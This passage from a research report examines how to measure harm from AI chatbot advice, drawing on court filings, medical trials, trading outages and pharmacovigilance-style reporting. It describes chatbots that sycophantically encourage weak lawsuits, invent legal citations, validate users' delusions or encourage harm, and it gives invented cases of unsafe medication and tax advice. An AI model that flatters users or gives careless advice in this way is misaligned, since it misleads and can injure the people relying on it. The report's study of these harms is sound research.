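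Some evidence suggests that people who sue with AI help bring weaker cases. The number of lawsuits with lawyers hardly changed, and Cohen-Sasson found that 79.4% of flagged complaints came from people who had not appeared earlier in the sample, compared with 70.2% of other complaints. In an interview with Law360 Pulse, he suggested that AI had removed two obstacles to suing. Writing a complaint used to be hard enough to deter people, and a lawyer might have warned them that their case was weak, whereas a sycophantic chatbot may encourage them.

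There is also some evidence that complaints written with AI help are drafted worse. Flagged complaints had a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 in the others. But federal judges want specific facts that make a claim plausible, and while a chatbot can easily add citations, it has only the facts that the plaintiff gives it. James Tyminski, a lawyer for defendants, told Law360 Pulse about a woman who filed five or six very long complaints, apparently with AI's help, before the court threw out her case. He thought she would have recovered something if she had had a lawyer.

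Other people have seen AI improve pro se cases. Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* quotes Vera Scanlon, a federal magistrate judge in New York, as having seen "better pleadings" from pro se litigants, as well as invented cases. Nan Zhong told Law360 Pulse that he had approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations before suing four universities with AI's help. He has since partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of the suits. Zhong probably would not have sued without AI, whereas Tyminski was comparing AI with a lawyer.

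AI could be doing all of these things at once. Cohen-Sasson suggests having experts rate the merit of a sample of complaints so researchers could compare equally strong cases. Researchers could also compare nearly identical claims, like the immigration cases in Vermont, since differences in their results would mostly reflect how well people presented them. Assigning AI help at random would separate the effects more cleanly.

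A rough calculation shows how much the extra settlements would have to be worth to cover the filing fees for the extra lawsuits. Among pro se cases that finish within 180 days, Shah and Levy found that dismissals rose from about 1,200 to 2,500 a quarter and settlements from about 390 to 900. Suppose that AI caused the whole increase and that none of these people would otherwise have sued. The extra 1,810 cases would cost about $733,000 in filing fees, so the 510 extra settlements would have to average about $1,400 to cover them. That seems a small amount, especially as courts waive many of the fees. But the calculation leaves out the plaintiffs' time, the judges' time and the other side's legal bills, which could easily be much larger than the fees.

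### Invented citations

The most visible legal errors are citations to cases that do not exist. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public list of court decisions that deal with such AI-invented citations. The list had reached 2,334 decisions by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). When the legal data company Vaquill downloaded the list on 12 October, 1,492 of the decisions were American. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of those, or 59%, and lawyers for 587.

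Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* can't give an error rate because it lists only decisions in which a court addressed fake citations. A judge may not notice a fake citation, or may dismiss the case without mentioning it. More than 100,000 pro se cases entered the federal courts in fiscal 2023–2025 alone, so the 885 decisions would be fewer than one for every 100 cases, even if all of them came from federal courts.

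The number of new decisions is falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to 23 November. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools for the decline, and he doesn't think the total is large. Since AI use in court was apparently still growing, the rate per AI-assisted filing has probably fallen faster than the count. But a judge can discover an invented case by looking it up, while it takes longer to catch a chatbot's misdescription of a real one. If models now make more such errors, the list will understate them.

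Few pro se litigants seem to pay a fine. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* reported in March 2026 that at least 24 in the United States had received monetary sanctions since the second half of 2023. Even if that number had since tripled, it would be only about 8% of the 885. Lawyers fare worse. Vaquill found a dollar figure for 158 of the 587 entries involving lawyers, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of about $110,000, though these amounts include orders to pay the other side's fees. Courts also imposed professional sanctions in 116 of the entries.

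Fines are the easiest harm to count, but they may not be the largest. A plaintiff with a good claim could lose because an invented citation made the judge stop trusting the complaint, and the list would record only the citation. But many of the people on the list would probably have lost whatever they cited. Pro se plaintiffs lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to a study cited in ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*.

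## Experiments and comparisons that estimate the effect of AI advice

A randomised trial can estimate what people would have done without a chatbot, which court records cannot show for those who sued with a chatbot's help, because chance decides who in the trial gets one. Reiter found that trials with real patients are rare. The largest is the Chinese trial.

### The Chinese hospital trial

*Generative AI in Outpatient Healthcare* (Chen et al., 2025) reports a trial run in June 2025 at a large public hospital in Sichuan Province. Patients there book specialists directly and see them for about nine minutes. Nearly half were farmers, and few were likely to be using chatbots already. Chen and colleagues registered the trial 12 days before it began, which makes it harder to change the plan unnoticed after seeing the results.

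The researchers randomised twice. They first divided the 179 doctors who saw outpatients during the trial into an "exposed" group of 117 and an "unexposed" group of 62. Then, whenever somebody booked an exposed doctor online, the patient had a 50% chance of receiving a link to a medical chatbot, along with a message from the hospital encouraging them to use it. This produced three groups:

| Group | Patient gets the chatbot link | Doctor sees other patients with the link | Completed visits |
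|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Yes | Yes | 5,828 |
| Control | No | Yes | 5,838 |
| Unexposed | No | No | 6,010 |

Comparing the treatment and control groups shows how the link affected patients of the same doctors. But a doctor who keeps hearing from chatbot users that antibiotics have side effects might start prescribing fewer to everybody, which would shrink the gap between the two groups and hide part of the effect. The unexposed group makes it possible to check for this. Its patients fared about the same as those in the control group, so the doctors do not seem to have changed how they prescribe.

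| Outcome | Average | Effect of offering the link | Estimated effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | 87% | −4.6 points | −27 points |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 18% | −2.2 points | −13 points |
| Antibiotics | 13% | −1.5 points | −9 points |
| Any diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 points | +16 points |
| Return visit within two weeks | 16% | −1.2 points | −7 points |

The chatbot warned patients about medicines and recommended tests freely, and their care shifted toward less medication and more testing. Six widely used models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, tended to give similar advice when the researchers gave them the patients' opening messages, so other chatbots might have similar effects.

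### From the offer to the users

Patients in the treatment group used the chatbot before only 998 of their 5,828 visits (17.1%). The 4.6-point effect is an intention-to-treat estimate, so it compares everyone who got the link with everyone who did not, whether or not they used it. Comparing only the users with the control group would reintroduce confounding, because the users were younger and more often male and employed.

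There is a way to estimate the effect on users without making that comparison. Suppose the link made no difference to the 82.9% who ignored it. The whole gap must then come from the other 17.1%:

4.6 = (0.171 × effect on users) + (0.829 × 0)

effect on users = 4.6 ÷ 0.171 ≈ 27 points

This calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The link and the hospital's message affected patients only by getting them to use the chatbot.
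- Nobody in the control group used it. Each link belonged to one appointment and then expired, so this is probably true, though some patients may have used other chatbots.
- One patient's access did not affect another patient's care. The unexposed group supports this.

Even if all three hold, the result applies only to the sort of people who use a chatbot when a hospital offers one. The effect could be quite different for the other 83%.

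The assumption about the link and the message is the doubtful one, because 27 points is a very large effect. Users sent about 1.25 messages on average, so if they would otherwise have received prescriptions as often as everyone else, one short exchange would have cut their chance of getting one from 87% to 60%. Among doctors who found patients' outside medical knowledge very helpful, the offer reduced prescribing by 10.4 points. If 17% of their patients used the chatbot too, the effect on those users would be about 61 points, which is hard to believe.

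The hospital's message may have made some patients who never opened the chatbot think harder about their visit. If it lowered prescribing by 1 point among these non-users, the effect on users would be (4.6 − 0.83) ÷ 0.171, or about 22 points. The 4.6-point estimate does not depend on whether the message affected non-users, so it is the safer number to quote.

### Whether the patients were better off

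None of these outcomes directly measures health. Return visits come closest, and patients with the link were slightly less likely to come back, but the evidence for this difference is weak. Chance would produce a gap that large between 5% and 10% of the time, and the result is no longer even marginally significant when the researchers account for similarities between patients of the same doctor. The difference is also hard to interpret, because patients who stayed away may have recovered, given up on the hospital or gone elsewhere.

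The researchers also surveyed patients after their visits, and 13% replied. In the treatment group, 83.3% were very satisfied, compared with about 86% in the other groups, and 84.5% intended to follow the doctor's recommendations fully, compared with 90%. A smaller share of patients replied in the treatment group than in the control group (11.0% and 13.5%), but that doesn't fully explain the gap in intended compliance. Equal response rates would have added about 150 replies from the treatment group, and even if all of those patients had intended to comply, the group's share would have risen only to 87%.

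In the hospital's records, however, patients with the link were about as likely as others to attend, buy the medicines their doctor prescribed and complete their tests. A chatbot may increase people's stated willingness to question a doctor more than it changes their behaviour.

Chen and colleagues rightly leave open whether the chatbot did more good than harm. Chinese hospitals are known to overprescribe, so fewer antibiotics could be an improvement. But a missing prescription is counted the same way whether the patient had a cold and didn't need antibiotics or had pneumonia and did. Likewise, an extra test may find a cancer or waste a farmer's money. Total spending did not change significantly, because patients spent less on medicines and apparently more on tests. Lower compliance is good or bad depending on whether the doctor's advice was sound. Outside doctors could help settle these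 questions by judging whether the treatment in a sample of visits was appropriate, without knowing who had the link.

### The AMIE trial and the rule of three

A smaller trial looked for danger directly. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested AMIE, a medical chatbot that Google built on its Gemini models, with 100 patients at a Boston clinic. Each patient described a problem to AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A doctor watched every conversation through a shared screen and had instructions to stop it for any of four reasons:

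- immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or somebody else
- serious distress caused by the conversation
- potential for clinical harm
- a request from the patient to stop

The doctors stopped none of the 100 conversations.

Seeing no conversations that needed stopping in a trial of 100 is somewhat reassuring, but the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3%. If a fraction r of conversations would need stopping, the chance of seeing none in 100 is (1 − r)¹⁰⁰. When r is 3%, that is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. Statisticians generalize this as the rule of three, which says that after n trouble-free cases, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3 ÷ n.

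| Conversations without a stop | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

The supervising doctors spoke up three times. One checked a patient's symptoms to rule out an emergency, one explained when to seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE when it described a past operation as upcoming. Three in 100 is compatible with a true rate between about 0.6% and 8.5%. These remarks are probably more informative than the absence of stops, because two of them concerned emergencies and a person alone at home would not have heard them.

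The patients also faced less risk than typical chatbot users. Clinic staff had already decided that none of them needed emergency care, and the trial excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints. Every patient had an upcoming appointment, and the supervising doctor talked to each one after the chat to correct any errors.

AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 90% of patients, and its top suggestion matched the final diagnosis for 56%. But the clinic sent AMIE's list to the patients' doctors before the appointment, and no test confirmed the diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients in the analysis. AMIE may therefore have influenced some of the diagnoses that the researchers used to grade it.

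The trial had no comparison group, so it cannot estimate AMIE's effect on anyone's health. In February 2026, Google announced a nationwide randomised study with the telemedicine provider Included Health, according to the American Hospital Association's *Google, Health Systems Collaborate on Evidence-Based AI* (2026). Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes the study as ongoing, and it seems to have no published results yet.

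### How many people a trial needs

Neither trial could have detected a change in the risk of a rare injury. If 1 in 1,000 patients normally suffers such an injury, the 998 chatbot visits in the Sichuan trial would have included about one case on average, and seeing none or two would not have shown whether the chatbot changed the risk.

The usual formula for the number of people in each group is:

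n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the injury rate without the chatbot and p₂ is the rate with it. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, meaning that 5% of trials would give a false alarm if the chatbot had no effect. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning that 80% of trials would detect an effect of the assumed size.

Suppose a chatbot raises the rate of serious injury from 1.0 to 1.2 per 1,000. To detect this increase, a trial needs n = 7.84 × 0.0022 ÷ 0.0002², or about 430,000 people in each group. If only 17% of those with access use the chatbot, the rate in the group with access rises to 1.034 per 1,000. The gap between the groups is then about a sixth as large, and because the formula divides by the square of the gap, the trial needs about 14 million people in each group.

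Ordinary outcomes are much easier to study:

| Rate without and with the chatbot | People per group if everyone with access uses it | If 17% use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 1.2 per 1,000 | 430,000 | 14 million |
| 1.0% and 1.2% | 43,000 | 1.4 million |
| 10% and 12% | 3,800 | 124,000 |

Existing trials are too small to study rare harms such as strokes. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes one in which 981 people used ChatGPT for 28 days, which may be enough to study common problems such as loneliness or dependence.

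Researchers running a new trial would also struggle to find a control group that does not use chatbots, because about a third of US adults already ask them about health. If 60% of the people with a free subscription used a chatbot and 40% of the control group did too, the researchers could learn only from the 20-point difference in use, and they would need about as many people as in the right-hand column. Trials are therefore better suited to measuring common decisions, such as whether to cancel an appointment or stop a medicine. Researchers can then estimate the injuries from what they know about the results of those decisions.

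### Outages

Sometimes people gain or lose access to a chatbot by chance, and researchers can study the effect almost as if they had run a trial. Economists call this a natural experiment. It works only if nothing else that affects the outcome changes at the same time.

He (2026), in *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, compared private investors' trading in each stock during 21 complete ChatGPT outages with trading in the same stock at the same time of day on the previous five trading days. The outages overlapped with US stock market hours in 2023 and 2024. The number of trades fell by 6.3% and their volume by 5.6%. The result held up after excluding days with company news or major economic announcements, which makes it less likely that busy news days caused both the outages and the change in trading.

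Fewer trades could be good or bad for investors. The study by He found that when ChatGPT was working, prices tended to fall briefly after heavy selling by private investors and then recover within days, which suggests that the sellers had overreacted. During outages this pattern weakened or reversed. But most of the differences were significant only at the 10% level, and He tested many time periods, so this part of the evidence is weak.

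*Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) also found less trading during outages but drew a more favourable conclusion, that AI-assisted trading makes prices more informative in the long run. Both results may be right, because He studied private investors, while the fall in trading that Cheng, Lin and Zhao found was larger for companies whose shares were held by short-term institutional investors. Research described in WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) found that private investors' trades began to match AI-derived sentiment almost as soon as ChatGPT came out, and that the match weakened during outages.

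These findings are good evidence that some people trade on what ChatGPT tells them. They don't show whether those people made or lost money, because the study had no data on individual accounts. The paper acknowledges that some investors may have switched to another AI tool during an outage, which would make ChatGPT's effect look smaller than the effect of AI in general. Outages are also short, so they are useful for studying decisions that people make within hours, but less so for decisions such as choosing a pension, which can wait until the chatbot is working again.

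### Launches and bans

When a company launches a feature in some places before others, researchers can compare what happens in those places. Suppose a health chatbot launches in one region six months before it launches in a neighbouring region. In those six months, hospital admissions for injuries from medicines rise from 50 to 56 per 100,000 people in the first region and from 50 to 53 in the second. The estimated effect of the chatbot is 6 − 3 = 3 extra admissions per 100,000 people. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that admissions would have risen equally in both regions without the chatbot. Researchers can partly check this by seeing whether admissions in the two regions changed by similar amounts in earlier years.

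ChatGPT launched in most places at once, so the studies of American courts had no region without it to use as a comparison and could not rule out other causes. No published study appears to have used a staggered launch to measure harm from a consumer chatbot's advice.

A ban lets researchers compare people who lose access to an AI system with people who keep it. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy from 31 March to 28 April 2023, after the country's data protection authority objected to OpenAI's handling of personal data, according to *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans* (2024). Several researchers compared Italians with people in other countries, but they mostly studied work. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, found that Italian financial analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies. *The Unintended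 Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* reports that Italian programmers' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days and then recovered, while *Beyond Code* (2025) puts the immediate fall in productivity at 8.7%. Estimates of the same ban's effect can evidently depend a lot on which programmers researchers study, how they measure output and how many days they include.

Some Italians also got around the ban with virtual private networks, which make a computer appear to be in another country. If losing ChatGPT reduces a person's output by 10% but 40% of users keep their access, researchers will measure a fall of only 6%. A study of health would have the same problem. A worse problem is that few people were asking chatbots about their health in early 2023, so a four-week ban would barely change the number of injuries. Nobody seems to have looked for an effect in Italian medical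 records.

### Comparing people with themselves

Drug safety researchers often compare each patient with the same patient at another time instead of with a control group. Factors that stay the same, such as sex, genes or a long-standing lack of a doctor, then can't confound the result.

In a self-controlled case series, researchers study people who have had a bad outcome and check whether it tended to come soon after the exposure. Suppose 300 people went to hospital with injuries from medicines last year, and each had asked a chatbot about medicines once that year. If the timing were random, about 6 of the injuries would fall in the week after the question (300 × 7 ÷ 365). If 12 did, the rate in that week (12 injuries in 7 days) would be about 2.1 times the rate in the rest of the year (288 injuries in 358 days).

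A case-crossover study of injured patients might compare each patient's chatbot use in the week before the injury with their own use in a week one month earlier. Patients who used a chatbot in both weeks or in neither don't affect the estimate. If 30 patients used one only in the week before the injury and 12 only in the earlier week, the estimated relative risk is 30 ÷ 12 = 2.5. This assumes that chatbot use isn't growing. If use doubles in a year, it grows by about 6% a month, which would make the estimate slightly too high, and comparing with a week one year earlier would roughly double the estimate.

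Both methods have a serious weakness, because whatever leads people to consult a chatbot may also raise their risk of harm. Someone who has just started a new medicine is likely to ask about it and also more likely to have a bad reaction to it, even if the chatbot's answer is perfect. Someone who asks about chest pain may already be having a heart attack. This alone could produce a relative risk of 2.1 or 2.5. In a case series, an injury can also prompt a burst of questions, which makes the timing harder to interpret unless researchers allow for it.

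These methods work best for drugs when the timing of a dose has little to do with the patient's health that day, as with routine vaccinations. The timing of a question to a chatbot usually does depend on the user's health. No published study seems to apply either method to chatbot advice.

### A possible study in health and one in finance

A model update could let researchers separate the effect of AI advice from the effect of whatever led people to ask for it. People who ask about a medicine in the month before an update have much the same reasons as those who ask in the month after, but they get answers from different models. A company could run both models on all the opening questions from those two months and pick out the ones that the old model answers unsafely and the new one safely. With the users' permission, researchers could then check hospital records for injuries in the weeks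 after those questions were asked.

This would also need far fewer people than an ordinary trial. Take the earlier invented figures, in which 5% of answers are unsafe, people follow 40% of those and 2% of the followers are injured, and add a background injury rate of 1 per 1,000:

| Who is in the study | Injury rate with safe answers | Injury rate with the old model | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
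| Everyone who asks | 0.10% | 0.14% | 117,000 |
| Only people whose question gets an unsafe answer from the old model | 0.10% | 0.90% | 1,200 |

Finding 1,200 such people each month would require screening about 24,000 conversations, a small number for a large AI company. The main assumption is that nothing else changed between the two months. A flu season or a news story about a drug could change both the questions and the injuries, so the researchers should repeat the comparison with several model updates. They should also compare injuries among people whose questions both models answer safely, since those injuries should stay the same.

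In finance, a stockbroker could fill the main gap in the outage studies by looking at individual accounts. Suppose customers who agreed to share their ChatGPT history normally make 1,000 equal-sized trades an hour, and the shares they buy trail the market by an average of 0.2% over the next year. During outages, they make 900 trades an hour, and the shares they buy trail the market by 0.1%. The shortfall adds up to 200% of one trade's value in a normal hour (1,000 × 0.2%) and 90% in an outage hour (900 × 0.1%). The 100 trades that happen only when ChatGPT is working would therefore trail the market by an average of 1.1% each.

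This assumes that ChatGPT affects whether people trade but not which shares they choose, and that people don't make the missing trades later. The broker could check for delayed trades by counting trades over the rest of the week, and could account for market conditions by using customers who never consult AI as a comparison group.

Noise in share prices is a bigger obstacle. If a typical share's return differs from the market's by about 30 percentage points in a year, detecting a gap of 0.1 points would take about 1.4 million independent trades in each group. Twenty-one one-hour outages would provide only about 19,000. Trading costs are much less noisy, and the broker knows them on the day of the trade. A sensible first study would measure how much more ChatGPT users spend on trading costs when the chatbot is working.

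## How drug-style harm reporting would work for AI advice

Most of the studies described so far began with a harm that somebody already suspected. Spontaneous reporting, in which patients, professionals or firms send in suspected cases unprompted, can also reveal harms that nobody thought to look for. Countries rely on it to monitor new medicines, and some writers want the same for chatbots. For example, Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Dangers of AI Chatbots* (2025) calls drug regulation a template, including public reporting of adverse effects after a product's release.

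### How drug reporting began

In the late 1950s, doctors in many countries gave pregnant women a sedative called thalidomide for morning sickness. It caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies. No country had a system for collecting suspected side effects, so detecting the harm depended on individual doctors noticing several such births. According to *Pharmacists’ Experiences on Adverse Drug Reactions in Saudi Arabia*, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Denmark set up the first spontaneous reporting systems in the 1960s, and the WHO began an international monitoring programme.

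The British system is the Yellow Card scheme, run by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Anyone can send in a report. The American equivalent is the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System, which receives nearly two million reports a year from industry and several hundred thousand directly from the public, according to *“Artificial Intelligence” for Pharmacovigilance* (Ball and Dal Pan, 2022).

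### What happens to a report

1. Intake: a drug company must prepare a report once it has an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspect product and an adverse reaction. Nobody has to prove that the drug caused the reaction.
2. Follow-up: staff ask the reporter for missing details, such as dates and other medicines.
3. Coding: staff translate the reporter's words into standard terms from a medical dictionary, so that "my stomach bled" and "gastric haemorrhage" count as the same reaction. They also keep the written account, which often contains details that fit none of the fields.
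4. Case assessment: specialists judge whether the drug could have caused the reaction, using the considerations of timing and other causes discussed earlier.
5. Signal detection: analysts look for reactions that turn up unusually often with one drug.
6. Study: researchers test the signal in medical records or a trial, where they can count everyone who took the drug.
7. Action: the regulator may add a warning, restrict who can take the drug or withdraw it.

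Whoever runs the database also has to remove duplicates, because a patient, a doctor and a company may all report the same case. This is hard even for drugs. When Ball and Dal Pan wrote, the FDA was still integrating software for detecting duplicates into its routine work.

### Finding a signal

Suppose a regulator has 600 reports about a new painkiller, of which 30 mention liver injury. To judge whether 30 is a lot, an analyst can compare the painkiller with every other drug in the database:

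| | Liver injury | Other reactions | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New painkiller | a = 30 | b = 570 | a + b = 600 |
| All other drugs | c = 100 | d = 7,900 | c + d = 8,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides liver injury's share of the painkiller's reports by its share of the other drugs' reports:

PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)] = (30 ÷ 600) ÷ (100 ÷ 8,000) = 5% ÷ 1.25% = 4

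A common rule, which British researchers proposed in 2001, counts a result as a signal if there are at least three cases, the PRR is at least 2 and the chi-squared statistic is at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the table departs from what chance would produce, and a value of 4 corresponds to roughly a 5% chance of a false alarm. The painkiller easily meets all three criteria, with 30 cases, a PRR of 4 and a chi-squared of more than 50.

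A PRR of 4 does not mean that the painkiller quadruples the risk of liver injury. The table contains only reports, and calculating a harm rate would also require the number of people who took the drug. The ratio also depends on how many reports the drug's other side effects generate. If 600 more people reported nausea from the painkiller, liver injury would fall to 2.5% of its reports and the PRR to 2, although the drug would be just as dangerous to the liver.

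### Missing reports and sudden surges

Most adverse drug reactions never reach a regulator. *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms* summarises a review by Hazell and Shakir, who gathered 43 estimates of under-reporting from 37 studies in 12 countries. The median estimate was that 94% of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. In studies of a particular serious reaction to a particular drug, the median was still 85%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian count of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition in which the skin peels away. Only 4% of those episodes had reached the national reporting programme.

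Multiplying the number of reports to correct for under-reporting is unreliable, because nobody knows what rate of under-reporting applies to a given drug. At 94%, each report represents about 17 cases. The 30 reports of liver injury would represent about 170 cases at 82% and 1,500 at 98%.

Under-reporting affects the PRR less, provided that people under-report everything equally. If they sent in half as many reports of every kind, the PRR would still be (15 ÷ 300) ÷ (50 ÷ 4,000) = 4. Publicity breaks this assumption because it encourages reports of one reaction to one drug. Suppose a newspaper links the painkiller to liver injury, and 60 people report old cases that they would not otherwise have reported. Liver injury now makes up 90 of the painkiller's 660 reports, and the PRR rises from 4 to about 11 even though no one else has been hurt.

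Long-term trends are ambiguous too. According to *Why are there deadly drugs?*, the number of serious reactions reported to the FDA rose 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005, growing four times as fast as outpatient prescriptions. The drugs may have become more dangerous, or doctors and companies may have reported reactions more diligently.

Surges in reports are likely to be worse for chatbots, which get far more press attention than most medicines. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) also points out that people may interpret their experiences through a label such as "AI psychosis" that they first encountered online, or even in conversation with a chatbot. A reporting form could ask when the harm happened and whether the reporter had heard of similar cases. Analysts could then check whether the pattern also appears in reports sent before the publicity.

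### What the analogy assumes

A drug-style system for AI advice would need five things to be true:

1. People can identify the product they used.
2. They can describe how much of it they had.
3. Somebody notices the harm and suspects the product.
4. Staff can sort the reports with a standard dictionary.
5. There are enough reports about other products to compare with.

These are all roughly true of medicines. They are doubtful for AI advice, but most of the problems have a fairly practical repair.

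### Products that change without notice

A packet of pills has a name, a strength and a batch number, but someone who asks ChatGPT a question may not know which model answered. Moëll and Sand Aronsson note that a chatbot's abilities can vary over time while its interface stays the same. Even a change to the hidden instructions a company gives its model can make the answers worse.

If analysts treat the chatbot as one unchanging product, they can easily miss a bad update. Suppose a chatbot attracts 100 reports a week, of which two normally involve someone stopping a necessary medicine. A faulty update raises that to ten of the 100, and the company reverses it after two weeks. Over the year, these cases make up 120 of 5,200 reports, or 2.3% instead of 2%, a rise that analysts could easily overlook. But if they separate the reports by version, the faulty one has 20 cases in 200 reports and the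 others have 100 in 5,000. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 10% ÷ 2% = 5.

If a harm report recorded the date and time of the conversation, the app, and whether the user was paying for it, the company could look up which version of the AI gave the advice, as a vaccine maker can look up a batch. An identifier attached to each conversation would be better, because companies often test several versions at once.

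Existing reports often lack dates. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 reports of mental health harm that people had sent to the Human Line Project, a support group. Only 86 gave the month in which the harm began, and most of those dates fell between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, and ChatGPT gained the ability to remember past conversations. The timing suggests that these changes may have contributed to the harm, but Morrin and colleagues note that growing use could also explain it. The reporting form also opened in August 2025, and people who filled it in soon afterwards would naturally have described recent events.

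### What counts as a dose

A doctor can record that a patient took 20 milligrams of a drug twice a day for a month. The amount of advice is harder to define, because a sentence about how many tablets to take can cause harm after one reading, while a delusion may grow over months. Among the 64 Human Line reports that included how long the person had used the chatbot, the median was 12 months.

For a single decision, the dose is the advice itself, so the report should quote it and record how strongly the chatbot recommended it. For long use, Au Yeung and colleagues propose that doctors take a "technological history". This covers how often and how late at night the person used the chatbot, how attached they became to it, whether it influenced important decisions and what happened when they stopped using it. The last item gives the doctor a rough form of dechallenge.

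### Who notices the harm

A patient who gets a rash after taking a new pill can easily connect the two, but harm from advice usually looks like ordinary illness or bad luck, and the person may still think the advice was good. This is particularly likely with delusions. In the Human Line reports, friends and relatives described a loss of insight, meaning that the person couldn't recognise that something was wrong, 38 percentage points more often than the affected people did. Morrin and colleagues suggest that people in a delusional episode are less able to report it, but add that relatives may write in mainly about the worst cases.

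A scheme should therefore accept reports from other people, and services that see the harm should ask where the person got the idea. These could include pharmacists, court help desks and debt advisers as well as poison centres. Au Yeung and colleagues also want companies to give users and their families an easy way to report harmful chatbot behaviour. This would help where a family can see the conversation, but a button in the app is no use to someone who discovers the damage two years later.

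### A dictionary for bad advice

The medical dictionaries that drug regulators use have a term for a bleeding stomach, but they were not designed to record that a chatbot failed to ask about other medicines, or that a tenant lost a claim by missing a deadline.

Some recent classification work describes types of harm without counting cases. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) illustrates self-harm with three composite narratives. One draws on a warning from the American Psychological Association, one on OpenAI's figures for users who show signs of suicidal thinking, and one on an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm. Companies can use a composite to decide what to test for, but it doesn't belong in a table of cases because it has no identifiable patient.

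The Human Line reports give some idea of what people can code consistently. Pairs of clinically experienced raters read each report, and Morrin and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if the raters agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 if they always agree:

| What the raters looked for | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Death by suicide | 1.00 |
| Involuntary admission to hospital | 0.78 |
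| Admission to hospital | 0.74 |
| Delusions | 0.52 |
| Chatbot validated the person's beliefs | 0.52 |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 0.44 |
| First appearance of a new mental illness | 0.35 |

Raters agreed much more about events such as a hospital admission than about what the chatbot had done. They worked from short accounts written from memory, so transcripts would probably help.

A workable dictionary could use three codes for each report. The first would describe the fault in the advice, such as a wrong fact, a missing warning, false reassurance or encouragement of a bad plan, with "unknown" as an option. The second would describe what the person did, such as starting a medicine, delaying a visit, selling shares or filing a lawsuit. The third would describe the outcome, using existing medical terms where they fit and short new lists of legal and financial outcomes. Two people should code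 each report independently until they agree often enough for one person to do it alone.

### When one chatbot dominates

A PRR compares one product with the rest of the database. This works well when the database holds thousands of drugs, but it can miss a harm that all chatbots cause. Suppose a scheme has 10,000 reports about chatbots, of which 9,000 concern the most popular one. If 10% of those reports and 10% of the reports about its rivals involve somebody stopping a necessary medicine, the PRR is 1, even if every chatbot is encouraging people to stop their medicine. This could happen because many models are sycophantic.

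The best fix is to collect reports of harmful advice from any source on the same form, with boxes for websites, social media, friends and professionals as well as AI. If 10% of the reports about chatbots involved stopping a medicine, but only 2% of the reports about other sources did, chatbots would have a proportional reporting ratio (PRR) of 5. Part of that difference could arise because people may ask chatbots more questions about medicines than they ask their friends. Comparing versions of the same chatbot partly avoids this problem, because its users ask similar questions from month to month.

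Raw shares of reports are even easier to misread. ChatGPT accounted for 68% of the Human Line reports, but the Pew figures imply that about nine in ten American chatbot users use it (44% of adults use ChatGPT, and 49% use any chatbot). The 68% is therefore not evidence that ChatGPT is worse than its rivals.

### A minimum report for AI advice

The drug system's four items adapt fairly easily to AI advice. They become an affected person, a reporter, an AI system with the date of use, and a bad outcome. A report on AI advice also needs to include the advice itself and what the person did, if anything, because of it.

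The other fields in this draft are optional, but they would make a report much more useful. Both cases are invented:

| Field | Health case | Financial case |
|---|---|---|
| Person affected | Man, 52, England | Woman, 61, England |
| Reporter | Hospital pharmacist | The woman herself |
| System and time | Chatbot A, free phone app, 3 March 2026, about 9 pm | Chatbot B, paid web version, 14 May 2026, about noon |
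| Question | Which painkiller to take for a sore knee, having mentioned that he took lithium | Whether she would owe tax if she withdrew her whole £60,000 pension |
| Advice | Ibuprofen three times a day, with no warning about lithium | The whole amount would be tax-free |
| Action | Took ibuprofen for nine days | Withdrew it all in one tax year |
| Outcome | Lithium poisoning, five days in hospital | £13,946 in income tax |
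| Likely action without AI | Would have asked a pharmacist | Would have withdrawn £20,000 a year for three years |
| Other possible causes | A stomach bug had dehydrated him | A friend had told her the same thing |
| Evidence | Transcript and blood tests | Tax statement, but no transcript |
| Codes | Missing warning; started a medicine; lithium toxicity | Wrong fact; withdrew savings; tax loss |

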